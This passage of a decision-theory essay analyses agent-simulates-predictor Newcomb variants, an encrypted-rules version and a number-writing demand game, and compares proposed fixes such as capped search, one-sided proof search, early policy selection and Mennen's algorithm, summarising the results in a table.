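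An agent whose default is to one-box would get the million, but only by luck. Suppose a second encrypted description looks the same until it is decrypted, but its rules pay $1,000,000 for two-boxing and nothing for one-boxing. An agent that commits before decrypting can't tell the two apart, so it gets nothing in one of them. In the first variant, the agent knew the rules from the start and could commit to a choice before simulating, but here it has no reason to prefer either choice until it simulates.

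Mennen thought that the agent might succeed by using the simulation to understand the problem but not to model the predictor. The predictor, however, can't simulate an agent that is fully simulating it. Mennen suggested that the predictor could skip that part of the agent's computation if it could verify or assume that the agent would simulate it correctly, and would then only have to simulate the agent on the decrypted problem.

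The challenger asked what principle would tell an agent to discard conclusions it had already reached. Mennen replied, "I don't have a good answer to that."

A programmer who knew the problem in advance could write such an agent with two stages. The first computes the key, decrypts the rules and passes on only the rules. The second is a capped agent that starts afresh on the decrypted problem. The predictor would have to be given the rules, because it can't write out its own transcript to decrypt them. The second stage then faces ordinary ASP, and it can earn the million if its cap suits the predictor.

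This answers the challenge for one problem, but the programmer has decided which facts the agent may use and which it must discard. The two kinds can also be hard to separate. If the decrypted description included the fact that the opaque box is empty, for example, the first stage would pass on that fact along with the rules, and the second stage would two-box.

Policy selection, in which an early state decides how to act on later beliefs, offers a possible principle for ignoring the verdict, since the agent would have chosen to ignore it before learning it. The early state could adopt a policy such as "decrypt the rules, then do what would have been best to commit to under those rules". However, it would have to choose this policy without knowing the rules, and the predictor would have to work out what the policy recommends. *Predictable Exploration* leaves open how early a state can be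 trusted to make such decisions. Encrypting the rules makes this question harder, because the early state knows less.

The one-sided agent isn't harmed by learning the verdict, but it has to know which outcome to look for, and that depends on the rules. The predictor also has to prove that the agent will one-box after decrypting the rules, and nobody has shown that it could do so within its proof-length limit.

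### The demand game

In ASP, the weaker party is the predictor, which gains nothing from its prediction. In Slepnev's number-writing game, the weaker party can gain. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write a number, and each is paid the number they wrote only if the two numbers sum to 10 or less.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine that the human who writes 9 knows only that UDT is a very powerful predictor. Their proof-based agent starts with the best payoff, checking for each number in turn whether PA proves that writing it yields $10, and then does the same for $9 and so on down. Because the human has written 9, no number yields more than $1, so the first 99 checks fail. The agent then finds that writing 0 doesn't yield $1 but writing 1 does, so it writes 1 and the human gets $9. Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory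 that greater predictive power could harm an agent, and described the human as having something like an "epistemic high ground".

Stopping early doesn't help against this human. The human has already written 9, so the agent can earn at most $1, and an agent that doesn't know about the 9 is likely to earn less. If it writes 5, the numbers sum to 14 and it gets nothing. The agent that Soares and Fallenstein describe takes the first option on its list if its search ends without a proof, and if that option is 0, it also gets nothing.

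A cap may not even keep the agent from learning the human's demand in the demand game. In ASP, an agent that stops after a million steps does not learn the predictor's verdict, because the predictor's search takes a billion steps. But the human barely calculates. A program playing the human's part could be a single line that returns 9, and any agent able to analyze the game would discover this.

Stopping early helps if the human examines the agent's program before choosing. Suppose the human retraces the agent's run and writes the number that earns the most against the agent's number. If the run is too long to retrace, or no number would earn anything, the human writes 9. The capped agent can now prove that if it writes 9, the human will write 1. It writes 9 and gets $9. An agent that simulates the human still gets $1, because its run is too long to retrace and the human therefore writes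 9.

Which agent does better depends on how common each kind of human is. Let p be the proportion of humans who examine the program; the rest always write 9. A capped agent that writes 9 gets an average of 9p dollars, and the simulating agent gets $1 from everyone, so the capped agent does better if p is more than 1/9. But when the capped agent meets a human who always writes 9, both get nothing, whereas the simulating agent would get $1.

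A human who knows that agents behave this way also has a reason not to examine their programs. A human who examines a capped agent's program ends up accepting $1, while one who ignores it gets $9 if the agent gives in and nothing if it doesn't. Each player wants the other to adapt, and if both commit to $9, neither is paid. ASP has no such contest because the predictor only has to match what the agent does.

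### Who adapts to whom

Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* compared the demand game to Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly cannot swerve wins against one who can. One reader pointed out that the human could get the same result by showing the agent the number and leaving the room. Another suggested that the agent modify itself to always write 9. That would work only if the human found out before choosing.

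The same thread includes a smaller version in which the numbers may sum to at most 3. A player who writes 1 gets $1 whether the opponent writes 1 or 2. A player who writes 2 gets $2 if the opponent writes 1 and nothing if the opponent writes 2. If p is the probability that the agent predicts a 2 and so writes 1, the human expects $2p from writing 2. This is more than the safe $1 whenever p is above one half, so the agent doesn't have to be a perfect predictor to be exploited.

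A reader of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* doubted that an updateless agent would write 1. The agent could reason that if it always wrote 5, it would be known as impossible to bully, and the human would be less likely to write 9. The reply was that a proof-based agent writes 1 by definition. Most people agree on how an ideal agent should reason here, but nobody had yet written an algorithm that reasons that way.

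A one-sided search gives the agent some bargaining power, but the result depends on the human's program. Suppose the agent writes 9 if it proves that the human writes 1, and writes 1 otherwise.

- **The human writes 1 if a search proves that the agent writes 9, and otherwise writes 9.** By the argument that makes two FairBots cooperate, both searches succeed if their bounds are large enough. The agent gets $9 and the human gets $1.
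- **The human uses the same program as the agent, with the same bound.** If there were a proof that the human writes 1, swapping the names of the players would give an equally long proof that the agent writes 1. Both searches would succeed and both players would write 9, so both proofs would be false. A sound system has no such proofs, so both players write 1 and leave $8 unclaimed.

### The fixes compared

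Two kinds of reordered search give different results in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. The best-payoff-first agent of *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* two-boxes, while the one-sided agent one-boxes if the predictor's bound is large enough.

In the table, "shown" means a proof or a complete step-by-step argument supports the result under the assumptions already given. "Argued" means the support is informal, and "unknown" means nobody has settled the question. The demand game column assumes a human who writes 1 if they can tell that the agent will write 9, and otherwise writes 9. Against a human who always writes 9, no agent can get more than $1. The entry for early policy in ASP relies on Demski's argument about policy selection.

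| Fix | ASP | Simulation as output | Simulation as key | Demand game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | $1,000,000 with a suitable cap (shown) | $0 with the same cap (shown) | $1,000 if the default is to two-box (argued) | $9 with a suitable cap (argued) |
| Running-time reasoning | $1,000 (shown) | $1,000 (argued) | $1,000 (argued) | $1 (argued) |
| Reordered search, best payoff first | $1,000 (shown) | $1,000 (shown) | $1,000 (shown) | $1 (shown) |
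| Reordered search, one-sided | $1,000,000 (shown) | $1,000,000 with a simulation subroutine (argued) | Unknown | $9 (argued) |
| Early policy | $1,000,000 if chosen early enough (argued) | $1,000,000 (argued) | Unknown | $9 (argued) |
| Mennen's algorithm | $1,000,000 (argued) | $1,000,000 after modification (argued) | Unknown | Unknown |
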